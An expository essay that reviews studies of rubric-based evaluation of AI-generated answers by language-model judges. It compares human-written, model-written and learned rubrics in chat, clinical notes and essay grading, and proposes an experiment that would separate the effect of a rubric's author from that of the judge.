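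A judge's own rubric may not help on the hard pairs either. Sun and colleagues' five judges averaged 57.4% accuracy with no rubric and 57.3% with their own. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% in their test, compared with 40.2% in the original study, although the prompts were very similar.

The human rubrics and the preference labels may also share assumptions, which is a harder problem. The rubric writers didn't see the answers, so they couldn't just describe the preferred one. But convention partly determines whether an answer should ask for an interest rate or assume one and say so. If the labelers and the rubric writers follow the same convention, the rubrics will predict the labels even where other users would disagree.

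Safety is the clearest case, because refusing certain requests is correct under the labels and required by the human rubrics. Gemini-3-Flash scored 25.3% on the safety pairs with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. Since safety makes up only 7% of the benchmark, it accounts for about 4.6 points of Gemini's overall gap between the two kinds of rubric, compared with about 10 for chat, where taste matters most. The gap was smallest, at 11 points, in instruction following, where the question states many of the requirements.

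The annotators who reached 92% with human rubrics never judged the pairs without them. Testing similar annotators without rubrics could separate knowledge from convention. If they reached 90%, the rubrics would mostly be a record of what such people already prefer, whereas a score of 60% would mean that the rubrics provided knowledge the annotators lacked. The test should also include people from a different background, because they might not share the convention.

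### Learning the criteria from preferences

Sun and colleagues nearly closed the gap without asking anyone to write a rubric. They trained on 36,591 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B saw which answer people had preferred and proposed criteria on which it did better than the other. The software merged duplicates, which left a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For a new question, a small network selects criteria from the bank, and the judge compares the two answers on each one. The result is

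$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i \, w_i \, z_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to this question, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $z_i$ is positive if the judge finds the first answer better on that criterion and negative if it prefers the second. The first answer wins if $F$ is above zero. Training adjusts the relevance scores and weights so that preferred answers win clearly, then adds criteria for the pairs that were close or wrong. Support vectors, in the classification method that gave the paper its title, are likewise the cases nearest the boundary.

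On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B judged with 59.0% accuracy using its own rubrics, 82.8% using the learned criteria and 83.1% using human rubrics. The learned criteria therefore reduced the gap to human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3. Four other judges using the same criteria reached 77.4% to 82.4%.

This is good evidence that a judge can match people's preferences without criteria written by a person. It doesn't show that the model worked out what mattered on its own, because people supplied 36,591 preferences. RubricBench also took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test, but the remaining examples would still reflect the tastes of the people who labeled them. The method may have learned those tastes, and the human rubrics may do well partly because they reflect the same tastes.

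Most of the gain came from the weights. When Sun and colleagues kept the same selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. With only the top criterion for each question, accuracy was still 81.5%. This is awkward for content validity, because a rubric with one criterion covers almost nothing, yet a judge using it picks winners nearly as well as with a full human rubric. In the Crohn's example, a judge using only F would pick the plain answer, but it would also give full marks to an answer that mentioned weight loss and then recommended harmful foods.

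Similar accuracy can also make two rubrics look interchangeable when they often lead to different verdicts. The learned criteria were right on 82.8% of the 1,147 pairs and the human rubrics on 83.1%, but they led to opposite choices on 307 pairs (26.8%). Of these, the learned criteria were right on 152 and the human rubrics on 155. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, and the learned criteria favored a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text. The bank of learned criteria had none on whether the answer had done the task, and 118 of its 159 criteria on code were about format.

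### Research reports and clinical notes

Experts sometimes prefer machine-generated rubrics to ones that people wrote. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark for long reports on computer science questions. The benchmark's software builds each rubric by extracting key points from several AI-written reports and merging them. Five experts each chose five questions. For each question, they compared three reports and then ranked three rubrics. The merged rubrics won 70% of their 50 comparisons, rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and human-written rubrics from an earlier project won 28%.

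The experts ranked rubrics by how much important content they covered, how comprehensive they were, and how usable they were for the comparison just completed. The first two standards favor a long list. The experts had also just read reports of the kind that supplied the pooled criteria, so those criteria may have seemed natural to them. If every report had omitted the same point, the pooled rubric would probably have omitted it too. Hwang and colleagues did not grade the reports with all three rubrics, so the study does not show which one leads to better verdicts.

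Their other results show how hard it is to decide what counts as a better verdict. In one test, the judge's scores for coverage agreed with experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but with the same experts' ratings of coverage on 58.3%. Ties counted as a separate outcome, so guessing would not necessarily give 50%. Some experts cared more about citations or relevance when choosing a favorite, so someone who checked the rubric only against overall preferences would have judged it far too harshly.

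*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing verdicts. For each of 823 clinical cases, two clinicians each wrote a rubric and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third. Seven versions of Hyperscribe, software that turns recorded consultations into patient records, each produced ten notes per case. The same model scored the notes with all three rubrics.

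Kendall's tau measures how similarly two rubrics rank the notes. It is the share of pairs of notes that the two rubrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the range of medians.

| Versions of the software | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

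With the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. The agreement was modest in every case. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.40 means two rubrics put 30% of pairs in opposite orders.

Shah and colleagues attribute part of the convergence to better notes. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, which left less difference for any rubric to detect. They attribute the rest to the model's rubrics improving, but this can't be right if o3 wrote one rubric per case and the researchers used it throughout while the notes changed, as the paper's count implies. Perhaps the later notes differed more in ways that o3's criteria covered.

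The design also made the rubrics more alike. Every one had to include a criterion on completeness and another on not repeating information already in the chart. Since o3 wrote four to six criteria per rubric, at least a third of its criteria were on required subjects. Clinicians could also begin from a starter rubric. But only the clinicians' rubrics had to score their writer's favorite note above the least favorite in every run, which probably gave those rubrics an advantage.

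The strongest argument for o3's rubrics is their cost, about $0.02 each compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. A cheap rubric that ranks notes roughly as a clinician's does may be enough to detect whether a new software version is worse than the last. Hyperscribe's maker funded the study and employed several of the researchers, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Rubrics that favor a model's writing

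*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* shows how a rubric can influence scores given by human readers. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature helped adapt an official writing framework and then scored 30 essays. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points out of 100 and the students' 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Correct spelling and suitable register accounted for 8.19 points of that gap. Students scored higher than the models for creative content and natural Korean phrasing.

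The revised rubric gives half its points to expression, which includes spelling and register, while the official framework gives expression 10 points of 45. Based on the published averages, the models would still lead by about 18.9 points if expression had its official share and content and organization kept their proportions to each other. Relative to the points available, the models' advantage was even larger in organization than in expression.

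The students would match the models' scores only if the weight on creative content rose from 10 points to about 70. The three readers agreed only weakly about creativity, so a rubric that weighted it so heavily would produce unreliable scores. The models' lead is therefore fairly robust to changes in the weights, but other criteria might have reversed it. Nobody in the study scored the essays with the official framework, so the effect of revising it is unknown.

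Researchers at Meta deliberately revised rubrics to favor human writing. According to the news site Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed sections from published computer-science papers and had models write replacements. Without a rubric, judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models. When judges used rubrics written by GPT-5.6, the replacement scored higher every time. These rubrics rewarded breadth and fluency and tended to penalize authors for leaving things out on purpose.

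The team then rewrote the instructions for generating rubrics, tested whether the originals scored higher, and repeated the process. Over seven rounds, the average score of the originals minus that of the replacements rose from −4.2 to +2.76. The test used only 52 sections, from 13 papers outside the training set.

The procedure assumes that the expert's version is better. Even if a replacement were clearer, the rubric would still be revised to favor the original. Blind human readers could have tested this assumption, but the 38 human judgments that Novaknown describes compared a trained model's writing with an untrained model's. The trained model won 35 of them, which is good evidence that rewards based on the new rubrics improved the model, though 18 of the judgments came from the researchers reading versions of sections from their own papers.

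### When the judge hardly matters

If the rubric is specific enough, changing the judge may make almost no difference. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from national examinations in Taiwan. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted each question's official answer and marking criteria, where the source had published them. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each ran at three levels of reasoning effort. All six configurations answered the questions, and each graded every set of answers three times.

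Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges only 0.2%. Nearly all the rest came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. More reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers by up to 0.143 of full marks, but more reasoning by a judge changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006. Stronger judges, including Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same scores.

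Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 questions. The figures below are intraclass correlations, which measure the share of variance that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges.

| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria, where published | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect, but removing the official answer as well lowered reliability and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The judge's scores still separated good answers from bad ones on questions it could solve itself, such as one in mathematics, but their spread shrank by about two thirds on questions that required the official key.

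The 0.2% does not mean that differences between judges can be ignored in general. Some of the variance between answers comes from differences in question difficulty, so it probably overstates how well the judges could distinguish two answers to the same question. On the essays, the six writers' scores were within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance the judge had. No human marked any of the answers, so the judges could have agreed on the wrong score. In RubricBench, where the human rubrics contained criteria but no answer key, accuracy ranged from 73.4% to 85.3% depending on the judge.

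Lin's result also doesn't show that criteria are unnecessary. An official answer to a mathematics question contains most of the content a marker needs, and an examining board has already decided that it is right. There is no official answer for the woman with Crohn's disease. If a developer wrote a model answer for her and left out the warning about undernourishment, every judge could agree that an answer without that warning deserves full marks.

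### An experiment that would separate author from judge

To compare groups of rubric authors fairly, researchers would need several judges to apply every group's rubrics to the same answers. Suppose they choose 30 dietary questions and collect eight answers to each, including some by clinicians and some with a known dangerous omission. Clinicians, developers, lay users, affected people and language models then write rubrics without seeing the answers. Each group needs several authors per question, say five, so that the researchers can tell differences between groups from differences between individuals. Four judges then apply each rubric to all eight answers to its question.

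A more useful measure than average scores is the share of answer pairs whose order reverses when only the rubric changes. If developers' rubrics gave every answer, hypothetically, ten points less, the average would fall but no ranking would change.

| What changes | Pairs that reverse |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same judge applies the same rubric again | 5% |
| The judge | 12% |
| The rubric, from one dietitian's to another's | 20% |
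| The rubric, from a dietitian's to a developer's | 32% |

In this example, switching from a dietitian's rubric to a developer's reverses the verdict on 32% of the pairs, 12 percentage points more than switching between two dietitians' rubrics. The estimated effect of belonging to another group is therefore 12 points, not the full 32. The researchers should also check whether this difference holds for every judge.

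A verdict that reverses when the rubric changes shows that the choice of rubric matters, but not which rubric is right. To determine that, clinicians who wrote none of the rubrics should judge independently whether each answer is safe, and patients should judge whether they could understand and follow it. The two judgments should be scored separately, because a rubric could predict one well and the other badly. The test should include ordinary questions as well as those that mislead judges.

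The cost would be manageable. The four human groups would write 600 rubrics, which would take 177 hours at the 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric that Shah and colleagues recorded. That would cost $17,700 at the $100 an hour they assumed for clinicians. Language models would write another 150 rubrics, and the judges would produce 24,000 scores. Recruitment and the independent safety judgments would cost extra.

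Several studies have carried out part of this design. *RubricBench* crossed two sources of rubrics with human and model graders, but on only 100 pairs. In its larger comparison, each judge's own rubric changed along with the judge, which mixes the effects of judge and rubric. Shah and colleagues compared clinicians' rubrics with a model's but used one scoring model, while Lin used many judges and one source of rubrics. Siro and colleagues had models apply criteria that models had written. None of these studies included rubrics written by developers, lay users or affected groups.

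A developer can do a small version of this comparison now. The dietitian and a patient could each write a rubric for the woman's question without seeing the other's, and one judge could score the same 20 answers with both. Of the 190 possible pairs of answers, the developer should read those whose order reverses between the rubrics and find the criteria responsible, starting with any pair where an answer that a clinician considers unsafe scores higher under one rubric.
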